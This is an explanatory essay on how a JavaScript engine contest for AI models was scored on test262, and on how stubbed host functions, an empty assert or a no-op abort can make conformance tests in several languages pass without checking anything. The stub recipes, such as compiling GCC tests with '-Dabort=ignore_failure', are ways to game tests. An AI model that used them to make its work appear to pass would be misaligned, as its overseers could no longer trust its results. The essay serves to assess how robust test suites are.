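Seconds_0 measured how much a program can score in *js262-faceoff* by always returning the same exit status. In this contest, several AI models each had to write a JavaScript engine in C without using code from existing engines. Each model worked through a coding agent for eight hours, plus about an hour to finish. Seconds_0 then scored each model's last committed version.

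The tests came from test262's `language` and `built-ins` folders at a fixed revision. They did not cover internationalization, older browser features or the unratified material tested in the `staging` folder. Most files ran once in each mode, for a total of 91,280 cases.

In an early version of the runner, a positive test passed if the engine exited with status 0 and reported no error, so the empty program passed about 79% of all cases. Seconds_0 then required ordinary positive tests to print a random string at the end, and the same program scored 0.

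*js262-faceoff* is self-published under the pseudonym Seconds_0, and its title page credits Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Seconds_0 also used Claude to run and score the contest, and most of the contestants were Claude models. Readers have good reason to be careful with the ranking, especially since it rests on a single run for each combination of model and agent set-up. The empty program's score requires much less trust, because anyone can predict it by counting tests.

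### Where the 79% comes from

Under the early rules, an empty program passes every case except the negative and asynchronous ones. If N is the total number of cases, its share of passes is

b = 1 − (negative cases + asynchronous cases) / N

Seconds_0 reports 4,647 negative tests, and the contestants' instructions include a figure of about 5,500 asynchronous cases. Together these are 10,147 tests, or 11.1% of the total. The empty program should therefore have passed about 89%, but its measured pass rate was ten points lower.

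The likely explanation is that both numbers count files, most of which run twice. In Seconds_0's selection, for example, the 664 files that use `$262` make 1,305 cases, or 1.97 runs per file. If that ratio also holds for the negative and asynchronous tests, the possible readings predict these scores for the empty program:

| 4,647 negative tests are | 5,500 asynchronous tests are | Cases the empty program fails | Predicted score |
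|---|---|---|---|
| cases | cases | 10,147 | 88.9% |
| files | cases | about 14,700 | 83.9% |
| cases | files | about 15,500 | 83.0% |
| files | files | about 20,000 | 78.1% |

Only the last row's prediction is within about a point of the measurement, so the instructions were almost certainly wrong to classify the asynchronous tests as cases. The agreement also gives the 79% some independent support, because the prediction uses nothing from the test of the empty program.

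The distinction affects any share calculated from these numbers. Dividing 4,647 by 91,280 gives 5.1%, but if the 4,647 are files, this is only the lower limit for the share of negative cases. The upper limit is 10.2%, or 9,294 cases, if every negative file ran twice. At 1.97 runs per file, the estimated share is about 10% for negative cases and 12% for asynchronous ones.

Under the early rules, an otherwise correct engine with a silent `print` would have lost roughly the same 12%. After the change, it would have failed nearly every test except the negative ones, since positive tests now depended on `print` as well.

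### Other trivial programs

The same counting gives a baseline for any trivial program, which is the share of cases it passes under a given runner. A program that always reports a `SyntaxError` would pass nearly all the negative tests and nothing else, or about 10% of the total. The random string does not change this score, because negative tests did not have to print it.

A more revealing example is a perfect JavaScript parser that never executes any code. It rejects every file with a syntax error and accepts every other file. Under the early rules, it would pass the syntax-error tests as well as the positive tests that the empty program passes, for a total of about 88%. It would fail only the asynchronous tests and a few negative ones. Such a parser is hard to write, but it doesn't implement arrays, function calls or arithmetic.

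The table lists these baselines alongside three engines that Seconds_0 scored. QuickJS-NG is an actively maintained fork of QuickJS, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote the other two.

| Program | A positive test passes on | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty program | exit status | about 79% | measured |
| Empty program | exit status and random string | 0% | measured |
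| Always reports `SyntaxError` | either | about 10% | estimated |
| Perfect parser, no execution | exit status | about 88% | estimated |
| Perfect parser, no execution | exit status and random string | about 10% | estimated |
| GPT-5.5's engine | exit status and random string | 45.69% | measured |
| QuickJS-NG | exit status and random string | 86.23% | measured |
| Claude Fable 5's engine | exit status and random string | 97.71% | measured |

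### Why the percentages are not on one scale

The empty program's 79% and GPT-5.5's 45.69% come from different rules. Under the rules that applied to GPT-5.5, the empty program scored 0.

Seconds_0 doesn't report how GPT-5.5's engine would have scored under the early rules, but does report that QuickJS-NG's score differed by no more than 0.08% between the two versions of the runner. A mature engine gains almost nothing from the looser rule because it normally reaches the end of a test or reports an error. If GPT-5.5's engine was similar in this respect, it would have scored far below the empty program. It failed a case whenever it ran a test and reached something it didn't support, while the empty program didn't run the tests at all and so couldn't fail this way.

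The 79% therefore measures how much the early runner would accept without evidence, not the share of a real engine's passes that were vacuous. QuickJS-NG's result suggests that hardly any of its passes depended on stopping early without an error.

Seconds_0 ranked the contestants' engines using a build that stops on memory errors and other undefined behaviour, but does not say which build produced QuickJS-NG's figure. This probably matters little, since GPT-5.5's ordinary build scored only 0.3 points higher than the one used for the ranking.

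The choice of tests matters much more. According to its website, QuickJS, the project from which QuickJS-NG descends, passes nearly 100% of test262 when the selected tests cover the features of ES2025, the 2025 edition of the language standard. Seconds_0 reports 82.47% for a 2025 release of the same engine. The two figures are compatible because Seconds_0's selection includes newer features. One of these, the date and time library Temporal, accounts for about 9,206 cases, so an engine without it can lose up to ten percentage points.

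### Correcting a score for the baseline

The obvious correction is to subtract the baseline. Exam designers do something similar when they adjust a multiple-choice score for guessing. If s is the score and b is the baseline, the adjusted score is

(s − b) / (1 − b)

The adjusted score is 0% for the trivial program and 100% for a perfect engine. QuickJS-NG scored about 86.2% under the early rules, so with the trivial program's score at b = 0.79, its adjusted score is 34%. If GPT-5.5's engine had kept its 45.69%, its adjusted score would be −159%.

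Neither number describes the engine well. The exam formula is meant for candidates who guess when they don't know an answer. An engine that lacks a feature usually reports an error and fails the test instead of exiting with status 0. But the formula deducts every case that the empty program passes, as if the engine had passed them all without implementing the features they test.

The published counts show how misleading QuickJS-NG's adjusted score of 34% is. Under the final rules it passed 78,710 cases. At most about 19,200 of these can be negative or asynchronous, because that is how many cases the empty program failed. The other 59,500 or more are ordinary positive tests, so QuickJS-NG ran at least 83% of the roughly 72,100 such tests to the end without reporting an error.

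The correction is more useful when a real engine might behave in the trivial way. An unfinished engine often rejects syntax it does not know, so it is reasonable to correct a weak engine's score for the 10% baseline from always reporting a `SyntaxError`. This would reduce GPT-5.5's 45.69% to about 40% and Claude Fable 5's 97.71% to about 97.5%. These adjusted scores are only approximate, because an engine that passes most positive tests does not reject everything, and most of its passes on negative tests are probably real.

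Separate counts for positive and negative tests would be better than any subtraction, but the total alone still limits how many of the passes could be negative tests. Seconds_0 suggests that much of GPT-5.5's score came from negative tests and simple positive assertions. The engine passed 41,702 cases, and at most 9,294 cases are negative, so negative tests account for at most about 22% of its passes. At least 32,400 of the passes were positive tests.

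Each selection of tests also needs its own baseline. In a folder of only syntax-error tests, the empty program scores 0% and the program that always reports a `SyntaxError` scores 100%. In a folder of ordinary tests for `Math`, under the early rules, the empty program scores 100% and the program that always reports a `SyntaxError` scores 0%. An engine's score can therefore differ between two folders because they contain different mixes of tests, even if the engine handles each kind of test equally well in both.

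A baseline of 0 for the empty program also doesn't rule out weak assertions. If a fault in the engine stops `assert.sameValue` from throwing, a test with a wrong answer still runs to the end and prints the random string. There is some reason to worry about wrong answers that cause no error, because GPT-5.5's engine ran six benchmark programs to completion and printed an incorrect result for every one. It also gave wrong answers to 3 of 40 hidden calculations that Seconds_0 checked outside the engine.

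## Host functions that stand in for engine internals

A random string printed at the end of a test shows that the engine reached the last line. The test may still not have exercised the rule it was written to check, because some rules of the JavaScript standard apply only after the engine has detached a buffer, created a second realm or reclaimed an unused object. Test262 relies on the host to create these conditions through `$262`. A host function that returns without creating its condition can raise or lower the score, depending on what the test checks next.

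### Detaching a buffer

An `ArrayBuffer` is a block of memory that scripts read and write through typed arrays. When a script sends a buffer to another thread, the engine can move the memory instead of copying it. The sender's buffer is then detached, meaning it no longer has any memory. The host function `$262.detachArrayBuffer` must detach a buffer on request, and in V8 (2016) it does this by calling an internal engine function. The 2024 edition of the standard added a `transfer` method that lets scripts detach a buffer themselves, but a test that used it would fail on any engine without that method.

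A test from V8 (2017) shows the usual pattern. It runs these lines for each kind of typed array, where `TA` is the constructor and `offset` the size of one element:

```js
var buffer = new ArrayBuffer(3 * offset);
$DETACHBUFFER(buffer);
assert.throws(TypeError, () => new TA(buffer));
```

If the host function does nothing, `new TA(buffer)` builds an ordinary array of three elements. No `TypeError` occurs, so `assert.throws` reports a failure. Even a correct engine fails the test, so its developers have a reason to look for the stub.

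`$DETACHBUFFER` is a wrapper from V8 (2016). It throws a `Test262Error` if the host has no `detachArrayBuffer` function, but it doesn't check the buffer after the call, so it can't detect a host function that does nothing. Waldron's test for the wrapper can't detect one either, because it replaces `$262` with a mock object and checks only that the wrapper calls the mock's function.

A few tests of detached buffers can pass with the stub. The `DataView` method `getInt8` must check its index before it checks for detachment, so `getInt8(-1)` throws a `RangeError` whether or not the buffer is detached. A test of this order would detach the buffer and require the `RangeError`, to catch engines that check for detachment first and throw a `TypeError`. With the stub, the buffer still has its memory, so those engines also throw the `RangeError` and pass.

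### A second realm that is really the first

`$262.createRealm` must create a new realm, install a `$262` object there and return that object. Shvayka uses it to test where a new array gets its prototype, the object that supplies its methods. Each realm has its own `Array.prototype`. `Reflect.construct` can create an array on behalf of another constructor, and if that constructor's `prototype` property isn't an object, the engine must use the default from the constructor's own realm. Slightly shortened, the test begins:

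```js
var other = $262.createRealm().global;
var newTarget = new other.Function();
newTarget.prototype = undefined;
var arr = Reflect.construct(Array, ['a', 'b'], newTarget);
assert.sameValue(Object.getPrototypeOf(arr), other.Array.prototype);
```

If `createRealm` returns the existing `$262`, `other` is the current global object, and `other.Array.prototype` is the same object as `Array.prototype`. An engine that always takes the prototype from the current realm then passes, even though the test is meant to catch that fault.

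A bug report from WebKit (2019) describes a JavaScriptCore bug in which a `Map` got the current page's `Map.prototype` instead of the one from an iframe. V8 and SpiderMonkey handled the case correctly. The fix by Shvayka (2020), in *Changeset 260732*, marked 88 test262 cases as newly passing. If `createRealm` had returned the current realm, most of those cases would probably have passed from the start, and test262 would have given WebKit's developers little sign of the bug.

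The same stub causes failures in tests that require two realms to differ, such as a test that the new realm has its own `Array` constructor.

### Running a string as a script

`$262.evalScript` takes a string, runs it as a complete script in the current realm, and returns the script's result or throws its error. JavaScript's built-in `eval` is not a substitute, because a variable that a string declares with `let` disappears when `eval` ends, while one declared at the top level of a script stays visible to later scripts. Two scripts in a realm may not declare the same `let` variable, and the second must fail before it creates any of its variables. A test of this rule could be:

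```js
let x = 1;
assert.throws(SyntaxError, function () {
  $262.evalScript("var y; let x;");
});
assert.sameValue(typeof y, "undefined");
```

An `evalScript` that does nothing fails the first assertion, and so does one that calls `eval`, where the second `x` causes no conflict. The last line is a weaker check. It should catch an engine that creates `y` before detecting the conflict, but `y` is also undefined if the string never ran. The empty stub would pass a test that contained only that line and a bare call to `evalScript`.

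### Garbage collection that may not happen

Garbage collection reclaims the memory of objects that a program can no longer reach, and the standard lets engines choose when to do it. A `FinalizationRegistry` calls a cleanup function after the engine has reclaimed a registered object. Balter (2019) tests that the engine calls this function at most once per object. The test registers an object, drops its references to it, requests a collection through `$262.gc`, and then runs its assertions between further requests.

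The test depends on a helper file from Ecma International (2019). After the first request for garbage collection, the helper checks for a reclaimed object and throws a special value, `asyncGC.notCollected`, if it finds none. The test's assertions then never run, and another function in the helper file, `resolveAsyncGC`, handles the thrown value. If it receives `asyncGC.notCollected`, it calls `$DONE()`, which reports success. It passes any other error to `$DONE`, which reports a failure.

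If `gc` is a stub that returns without collecting anything, an engine that calls the cleanup function twice for every object could pass the test. A host that can't collect and follows the rules by having `gc` throw an exception fails, because the helper receives a different error and reports a failure.

WebKit's copy of `resolveAsyncGC` has no `return` after `$DONE()`, so it then also passes the special value to `$DONE`. A runner that stops at the first message records a pass, but one that keeps reading and counts any failure message would record a failure if the second call printed one.

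The leniency is deliberate, because the standard never requires an engine to reclaim a particular object, and a test that failed whenever nothing was reclaimed would reject conforming engines. The leniency also affects few tests. The helper calls `cleanupSome`, a method that TC39 has since moved back to an earlier stage of its approval process, and an engine without that method fails regardless of what `gc` does. According to an issue filed with Test262, only three tests use the helper apart from those for `cleanupSome` itself, and published results showed passes on only three engines. The person who filed it doubted that most implementers ran these tests.

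### Concurrent agents

The standard uses "agent" to mean a thread of execution that can share memory with others. Test262 requires `$262.agent.start` to run a script in a new agent, `broadcast` to send shared memory to the agents, and `getReport` to fetch short messages they send back. Tests of `Atomics`, the built-in operations for shared memory, need all three. If `start` does nothing, `getReport` always returns null, and a test that waits for a message times out.

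A more elaborate stand-in could run each agent's script to its end on the main thread before starting the next. In a test where four agents each add 1 to a shared counter 1,000 times with `Atomics.add`, the total should be 4,000. An engine that reads the old value and writes the new one in two separate steps can lose additions when agents interleave, but it always reaches 4,000 when they run one after another. Running the agents on real threads can expose the fault, though not in every run.

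### When a stub raises the score

A stub does not create the condition that the real host function would. A correct engine therefore passes the test if its result without that condition (O) matches the result the test requires (E), and fails otherwise. The table applies this to the examples above.

| Stand-in | E, required by the test | O, without the real condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `detachArrayBuffer` does nothing | `new TA(buffer)` throws a `TypeError` | an ordinary array | fail |
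| `detachArrayBuffer` does nothing | `getInt8(-1)` throws a `RangeError` | a `RangeError` | pass |
| `createRealm` returns the current realm | the other realm's prototype | the same object | pass |
| `evalScript` does nothing | a `SyntaxError` | no error | fail |
| `gc` does nothing | at most one cleanup call | no cleanup call | pass, on some runners |
| `agent.start` does nothing | a message from the agent | no message | timeout |
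| agents run one at a time | a total of 4,000 | 4,000 | pass |

A stub therefore inflates the score only where the expected result is the same as if nothing had happened, assuming the engine handles the ordinary case correctly. An engine that threw a `TypeError` for every buffer would pass V8's detachment test with the stub, but would fail many other tests.

`createRealm` is the most deceptive case because the test reads its expected value through the stub. The expected value in Shvayka's test is `other.Array.prototype`, and the stub changes which object that is. V8's detachment test instead fixes its expected value in the source text as a `TypeError`.

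A stub helps only an engine that would have mishandled the real condition, if the comparison is with a working host function. It can also help a correct engine if the comparison is with a missing function, because nearly every test that depends on the function then fails.

### Optional functions in a scored contest

That second comparison applied in the contest that Seconds_0 ran. The instructions made `$262` optional, but its 1,305 cases, from 664 files, stayed in every contestant's denominator. An otherwise perfect engine without `$262` could score at most 98.6%. This prevents contestants from raising their percentage by leaving out the hard functions. But since the tests fail anyway if a function is missing, adding a stub can raise the score and can't lower it.

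According to the instructions, five members of `$262` (`createRealm`, `evalScript`, `detachArrayBuffer`, `gc` and `global`) would unlock an estimated 600 or more cases, and contestants should not expect to support `agent`. Claude Fable 5's engine failed 224 agent cases. If those are all the agent cases, the rest of `$262` accounts for 1,081 cases, so the estimate of 600 was probably a count of files.

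Host stubs can't explain the large gaps in the ranking. They could affect the order near the top, where Claude Fable 5's two runs, one with parallel sub-agents and one without, finished 844 cases apart. Nothing suggests that they did, but the random string would not have revealed them, because a test with a fake second realm still runs to its end.

The choice of host functions can change a test's verdict even when the engine stays the same. To validate the contest's runner, Seconds_0 ran the same version of Node.js through it and the official test262 runner on 1,855 cases, and traced some of the disagreements to the official runner's version of `$262`.

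### Simulated clicks and devices in browsers

Web Platform Tests (WPT) uses similar functions for things outside the engine, such as a user's click or a USB device. A script can create a click event, but the browser marks it as untrusted, so it can't, for example, open a full-screen view. The shared file `testdriver.js` therefore gives tests functions such as `test_driver.click(element)`, and each browser vendor supplies the code that carries out the action. If an automated run lacks that code, the call reports an error.

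The rule about O and E also applies here. If `click` returns without clicking, a test that waits for the button's event times out, but a test that a disabled button produces no event passes. A vendor could also implement `click` by calling the element's own `click()` method. A test that only waits for the click event would then pass even if the browser mishandled real mouse input, because the test would not use any.

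Hardware tests often use a fake device. In Chromium's tests for WebUSB, which lets web pages talk to USB devices, a JavaScript file replaces the browser service that normally reaches the hardware. A pass shows that the part of the browser nearest to the page handles the fake's replies correctly. It is good evidence about argument checks, error types and the order of events, but little evidence about whether the browser can find a real device or whether a real device would reply as the fake does. If the same developers misread the USB specification when they wrote the fake and the interface, both will contain the same mistake and the tests will pass.

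Browser tests of garbage collection also depend on test-only interfaces. WPT's helper, *gc.js*, tries `TestUtils.gc`, then a `gc` function that V8 exposes when started with a special flag, then an object found in some WebKit builds. If none of them exists, the helper prints a warning and the test continues, whereas test262's rules require an exception. The helper's documentation describes tests checking that a collection, if one happens, causes no misbehaviour. These tests also pass if no collection happens.

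When Deno, a JavaScript runtime built on V8, ran a WPT file on streams and garbage collection, it reported four passes and no failures, along with four warnings that the tests could not trigger a collection. Its developers then exposed the collector to the tests. WPT also has tests for weak references that Waldron built from test262's "maybe" tests, according to Mozilla's *[wpt-sync] Sync PR 24982*, so they have the same leniency.

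### One set of host functions for all browsers

WPT now contains its own `$262`, so browser vendors no longer have to write most of these functions to run test262 there. WPT builds them from ordinary web features. `createRealm` adds a hidden iframe, which has its own realm. `detachArrayBuffer` posts a message that transfers the buffer, which requires the browser to detach it. `evalScript` inserts a script element into the page, and agents are web workers, the browser's background threads. A deliberate stub is much harder to hide because the file that defines these functions is shared and anyone can read it.

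Web Platform Tests describes the integration as strictly following INTERPRETING.md, but some of the functions still do less than it requires. `evalScript` doesn't return the script's result, so a test that checked the result would fail on every browser. It may also miss errors from a second realm, because the provider looks for them in the original window while the browser reports them to the iframe's window. Unless other code passes them on, `evalScript` returns as if the script had succeeded.

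`gc` correctly throws an exception if the browser has no `TestUtils`. If `TestUtils` exists, `gc` starts a collection but discards the promise that would show when it has finished. Balter's test can then look for the reclaimed object too early, find nothing, and take the lenient path, even though the browser can collect garbage.

The agent functions use the features they help test. Workers count their messages with `Atomics.add`, and `sleep` calls `Atomics.wait`. A fault in `Atomics` would be more likely to cause a failure than a pass, because `broadcast` loops until the count equals the number of workers. Even in a correct browser, `sleep` doesn't work on a page's main thread, because browsers don't let that thread block and `Atomics.wait` throws a `TypeError`.

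Two stand-ins in the file are stubs. `leaving`, which an agent calls to announce that it has finished, is empty. This is harmless because the rules only say that the host may then terminate the agent. `AbstractModuleSource` should be a built-in constructor, but the provider has a placeholder that throws an error when called. JavaScript automatically gives this placeholder the name `AbstractModuleSource` and a `length` of 0, the values expected of a built-in constructor with that name and no parameters. A test of those two properties would therefore pass on a browser that has no such constructor.

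## Who does the checking in other conformance suites

In test262, the engine being tested also runs the code that checks its results. In suites for other languages and formats, the program that compares the actual result with the expected one can be the implementation itself, a program that the implementation compiled, a runner that the implementation's developers wrote, or a process that belongs to the suite. Which program does the comparison largely determines how small a stub can disable the suite's checks and how many tests would still fail afterwards.

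### Lua's built-in `assert`

Lua is a small scripting language that developers often embed in larger programs. Its developers publish the tests they use themselves. According to Lua's *Test suites*, no assertion should fail, and a run that ends with "final OK" went well. The tests need no assertion library because they call Lua's own `assert` function. According to Lua's programming guide, `assert` raises an error if its argument is false or nil and otherwise returns the argument.

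An empty function can disable a test262 helper, but it can't disable Lua's `assert`, because the scripts use the value that `assert` returns. The driver script for Lua 5.5 loads most of the test files this way, shown here with longer variable names:

```lua
local chunk = assert(loadfile(name))
local bytecode = string.dump(chunk, strip)
chunk = assert(load(bytecode))
return chunk()
```

`string.dump` converts the loaded file to bytecode and `load` reads it back, so every file loaded this way also tests that conversion. If `assert` returned nothing, `chunk` would be nil and `string.dump` would raise an error on the first file. The smallest stub that gets any further has to return what it receives:

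```lua
function assert(...) return ... end
```

With this stub, `assert(1 + 1 == 3)` returns false and the script carries on. The run still wouldn't reach "final OK", because Lua's tests of error messages include two lines that, slightly simplified, read:

```lua
local ok, message = pcall(function () assert(false) end)
local line = string.match(message, ":(%d+): assertion failed!$")
```

`pcall` calls a function and returns its error message if it raises an error. The stub raises no error, so `message` is nil. `string.match` requires a string, so it raises an uncaught error and the driver stops. The lines probably exist to check the line number in the message, but they also work as a safeguard.

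A stub that passes these checks is hard to write. Lua evaluates an argument before the call, so `assert(false)` and a failed comparison both give `assert` the value false. A stub that raises an error for one will raise it for the other, unless it inspects the code that called it. A new implementation could still pass if it had a second fault, a `string.match` that returns nil when it receives nil.

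Some of the individual checks also survive the stub, depending on how their authors wrote them. Two helpers in the same file test that a piece of code raises a particular error. Here they are, with some variables renamed and the second slightly shortened:

```lua
function checkerr (pattern, f, ...)
  local ok, err = pcall(f, ...)
  assert(not ok and string.find(err, pattern))
end

function checkmessage (program, text)
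  local message = doit(program)
  assert(string.find(message, text, 1, true))
end
```

`doit` runs a program and returns its error message, or false if there was no error. If the implementation fails to raise an expected error, `not ok` is false in `checkerr`, so Lua skips the call to `string.find`, and the stub ignores the false result. In `checkmessage`, the same failure passes false to `string.find`, which raises an error because it expects a string. With the stub in place, `checkmessage` still catches a missing error but not a wrong message, and `checkerr` catches neither.

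The "final OK" message is also useful, because the driver first compares version numbers and, if they don't match, writes a message and returns. A runner that read only the exit status could then record a pass although no test had run. But the final message is the same on every run, so any program that prints it looks successful. The driver also issues some warnings near the end, after the line "(there should be two warnings now)". No assertion checks them, so somebody has to read the output.

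Luau, a language derived from Lua, has a deliberate safeguard. Luau's tests of `assert` start by checking that it can fail:

```lua
if pcall(assert, false) or pcall(function() assert(false) end) then
  error('catastrophic assertion failure')
end
```

These lines use `if`, `pcall` and `error` but don't depend on `assert` to report the result, so they catch the stub above. They don't protect helpers built on `assert`. In Luau's adaptation of the error-message tests, the only line of `checkmessage` is commented out:

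```lua
function checkmessage (prog, msg)
  -- assert(string.find(doit(prog), msg, 1, true))
end
```

Lua's original file calls `checkmessage` more than 80 times. In Luau's version, any call to it checks nothing, because the helper doesn't run the program it receives. Luau's developers also loosened a neighbouring helper, `checksyntax`, and explained in a comment that their error messages differ substantially from Lua's, but that helper still requires an error to occur. The same explanation presumably applies to `checkmessage`, but replacing the line with `assert(doit(prog))` would have kept half of the check by still requiring an error.

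### Test libraries in Raku and Ruby

Raku, formerly Perl 6, has an official test suite named roast. Its test files call functions such as `ok` and `is` from a module named Test. Test Anything Protocol's *Testing with Raku* describes Test as a core module of every implementation, so each implementation supplies the library used to test it.

The module prints its results as text. In the example in Course of Raku's *The Test module*, a successful check prints `ok 1 - one equals one`, and a failed one would start with `not ok`. A function that did nothing would print neither. If the file begins with `plan 15`, which Raku's documentation describes as a count of the tests to expect, the number of results would fall short of the plan. The smallest effective stub is therefore an `ok` that ignores its condition and prints "ok" with the next number, plus similar versions of the other functions. A file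 would still fail if the compiler couldn't parse it, or if an uncaught error ended it before the planned number of checks. Files that end with `done-testing` instead of starting with a fixed count have less protection, because that call prints the number of checks that ran.

According to the README of roast, an implementation officially passes a test file only if it can run the file unmodified. Developers of an incomplete implementation can skip tests or mark them as unfinished, but only through special comments that a preprocessor reads. This rule protects the test files, but an implementation could weaken its own Test module without changing any of them. Roast itself supplies some extra helpers in Test::Util, a module that test files load alongside Test.

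Ruby's implementers share a test suite, ruby/spec, and the framework it runs on, MSpec, which the suite's contributors built for the purpose. A typical check is `(1 + 2).should == 3`. As with test262's `assert.js`, the implementation under test executes the framework's code but doesn't supply it. The smallest stub that would pass such checks is a `should` method that returns an object accepting every comparison, though an uncaught error in the tested expression would still cause a failure.

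MSpec is meant to use only the simplest features of Ruby, and it needs no files from the standard library, so new implementations can run the specs early. This also reduces the number of faults that could accidentally disable a check. But MSpec also has guards, which its documentation describes as conditions that control which specs run. If an implementation evaluated a guard incorrectly, the specs behind it could be skipped without causing a failure.

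### Perl's layered start-up order

Perl's developers deal with the same dependence by ordering the tests. A test library needs subroutines and a way to load files, so its results are poor evidence about an interpreter in which those may not work. The contributors' guide, as quoted in a Perl bug report, therefore recommends ad hoc tests in the earliest folders. Once these have covered subroutines and basic file loading, later tests can use a small library, `t/test.pl`. The guide reserves the full library, Test::More, for tests that run after the core language tests.

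An ad hoc test prints its own verdict. A short script from Perl's core tests shows the style, here without its diagnostic output:

```perl
eval "use $module ();";
if( $@ ) {
    print "not ";
}
print "ok - $module\n";
```

The variable `$@` holds the error from the last `eval`, if there was one. On failure the script prints "not " and then "ok", which together make "not ok". The script has no assertion function to replace, and if `print` did nothing, the "ok" would be missing too. A failure would show as a pass only if the interpreter had a fault such as an `if` that never runs its block, and that fault would break almost everything else as well.

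Perl's test folders usually run in the order `base`, `comp`, `cmd`, `run`, `io`, `op`, `uni` and `lib`, as listed in its harness script. Tests in `base` must run on miniperl, a reduced interpreter that the build produces first. In an older release, Perl's main test script aborts if any of these tests fails, so an interpreter with a fault at this level never gets a score on the later tests, where the same fault might have hidden other failures.

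Perl also has a test that enforces the rule about libraries. It reads the source of the files in `base` and `comp` and fails if any contains a `use` or `require` statement, with a few listed exceptions. It also forbids Test::More in nearly every other file under `t`, although the contributors' guide allows it there. Perl's developers discussed this contradiction, but it was still unresolved more than six years later.

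The layers reduce the dependence on the interpreter but don't remove it. The first line of Perl's harness script selects the newly built interpreter, so the implementation under test also executes the runner. According to a comment in the script, the assumption is that Perl "mostly" works by this point.

Even a sound testing library can cause a vacuous pass if it shares a process with the code it tests. For example, Test::More's `use_ok` function checks that a module loads successfully. According to a comment in the Test::More source, which cpancover's *File Coverage* reproduces, Test::More can't load Carp, a module for reporting errors, because `use_ok` might then succeed for a module that needs Carp but doesn't load it, as had already happened.

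### The exit of a compiled C program

GCC, the GNU project's compiler collection, has a group of "torture" tests, which its runner compiles with several combinations of optimisation options. According to GCC's *C Language Testsuites*, those in one folder only have to compile, while those in `gcc.c-torture/execute` also have to link and run. Each executable test judges itself. Here is the main function of one, slightly rearranged from a mailing-list message from GCC (2022):

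```c
int main ()
{
  double result = func (0.0 / -5.0, 10);
  if (__builtin_copysign (1.0, result) != -1.0)
    abort ();
  exit (0);
}
```

The first argument, `0.0 / -5.0`, is −0. The built-in function copies the sign of `func`'s result onto the number 1. If the compiled code loses the minus sign, the program calls `abort` and terminates abnormally. Otherwise it exits with status 0.

*Re: On the use of abort() in the testsuite*, a 2010 message from a developer on GCC's mailing list, explains this convention. The suite also has to run on embedded systems, sometimes over a serial port, and these don't reliably return the value that a program passes to `exit`. The tests therefore call one function to report a pass and a different one to report a failure. This also lets someone compile the tests with an option such as `-Dabort=my_favorite_abort` and link in a replacement suited to the device.

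The same option makes it easy to empty the suite:

```c
/* compile each test with -Dabort=ignore_failure */
void ignore_failure (void) {}
```

If `func` now returns a result with the wrong sign, the program calls `ignore_failure`, which returns, and execution continues to `exit (0)`, so the runner records a pass. The new name matters because GCC assumes that the standard `abort` never returns, so it needn't generate working code after the call. If the empty function kept the original name, the program could continue into unrelated code and crash, which would look like a test failure.

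On a desktop computer, the C library provides `abort`, so a compiler's developers have no reason to write one. Someone porting the suite to a new circuit board may have to write their own. They have no obvious motive to cheat, but could easily write an `abort` that sends a message over the serial port and then returns.

With the stub in place, a test still fails if it crashes, runs forever, or doesn't compile or link. For some tests, these are the failures that matter most. In 20000224-1.c, which *Add GCC Torture Suite Sources* copied into the test collection of LLVM, a rival compiler, a function runs a loop and then returns the constant 1. The main function aborts if the result isn't 1, but a miscompiled loop is more likely to run forever, which a timeout can catch without `abort`.

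Tests of whether the compiler removes unreachable code often don't need `abort` either. GCC's *Test Idioms* recommends putting a call to a nonexistent function, `link_failure`, in the code that should disappear. The program links if the compiler removes the call; otherwise the linker reports an error. For the program to link with the call still in it, somebody would have to define `link_failure` in the optimised build.

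A faulty compiler could also defeat both kinds of check without altering `abort`, by ignoring its input and always producing a program that exits with status 0. It would pass every executable torture test, much as an empty program passes test262's ordinary positive tests, but it would fail tests in other folders that look for specific warnings.

GCC's developers have also deliberately emptied individual tests. A 1997 entry in the changelog that Apple published with its copy of the suite records a change to "nop the test" on targets without trampolines. Trampolines are small pieces of code that GCC generates for some nested functions. On targets without them, the test can pass without testing anything. Recording it as unsupported would have been clearer.

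### WebAssembly's test scripts

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that browsers and other programs can execute. Its suite consists of scripts in a format that the specification's own interpreter defines, as the suite's WebAssembly README explains. A script contains modules and commands about them. This command, from an example in a WebAssembly toolkit's documentation, calls a function that adds 2:

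```wasm
(assert_return (invoke "add2" (i32.const 4)) (i32.const 6))
```

The command contains the expected answer but no code to compare it with the actual one. A runner has to make that comparison, and implementers commonly write their own. The runner in watgo's *Wasm Spec Harness* (2026) splits each script into commands and executes them in order. edadma's *Spec compliance* describes another, which handles about 53,000 assertions from 142 files and counts passes, failures and skips for each file.

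The four main commands need separate handling. `assert_return` compares a result, and `assert_trap` requires a run-time error. `assert_malformed` requires the implementation to reject a module that it can't decode. `assert_invalid` requires it to reject a module that it can decode but that breaks a rule, for example by adding an integer to a floating-point number. The smallest stub for most of the suite is a runner that calls the function for `assert_return` and ignores the result. Modules that don't compile and calls that end in an unexpected error would still fail, as would the other three commands. If the runner also accepted any error for those commands, an unfinished implementation could pass many of them by accident.

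A runner outside WebAssembly has a clear advantage over a helper inside the language, because a fault in the implementation's integer comparison can't hide the implementation's wrong answers. The runner and the implementation may still share some code, though. Watgo, for instance, uses its own text parser to compile the modules in a script. If a runner used the same faulty parser to read a floating-point number in a module and the expected value in a command, the two errors could cancel out.

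The separation disappears when the checks run as JavaScript in the same engine as the WebAssembly code. A JavaScript version from the WebAssembly toolkit has functions for these commands. The functions for `assert_malformed` and `assert_invalid` both accept any `CompileError` and differ only in their failure messages, so an engine that wrongly fails to decode a module can pass a test meant for its validation rules.

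The scripts also need a host module, `spectest`, from which they import printing functions and a few other items. One test in an older WebAssembly script calls a function that passes several numbers to these printing functions:

```wasm
(assert_return (invoke "print64" (i64.const 24)))
```

The command has no expected value, so it checks only that the call returns, not which numbers the printing function receives. An empty printing function passes, and so does an engine that sends the wrong numbers to a correct one. A `spectest` module that supplied a function for every name a script requested would be a worse stand-in. `assert_unlinkable` commands can catch such a module by importing a name that shouldn't exist, but several of them are commented out in this copy of the script.

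A WebAssembly README lists the toolkit's files, which include `spectest-interp-assert-failure.txt` and `spectest-interp-error-count.txt`. Judging by their names, these check that the toolkit's own runner reports failed assertions and counts errors. They don't check runners that other implementers write.

### Published data with no runner

JSON Schema is a language for describing what a JSON document may contain. Its test suite is a collection of JSON objects, and according to the README, using it should require only a JSON parser. Each test has a schema, a piece of data and a `valid` field that is true or false. The documentation defines the test runner as an external program written by a user of the suite.

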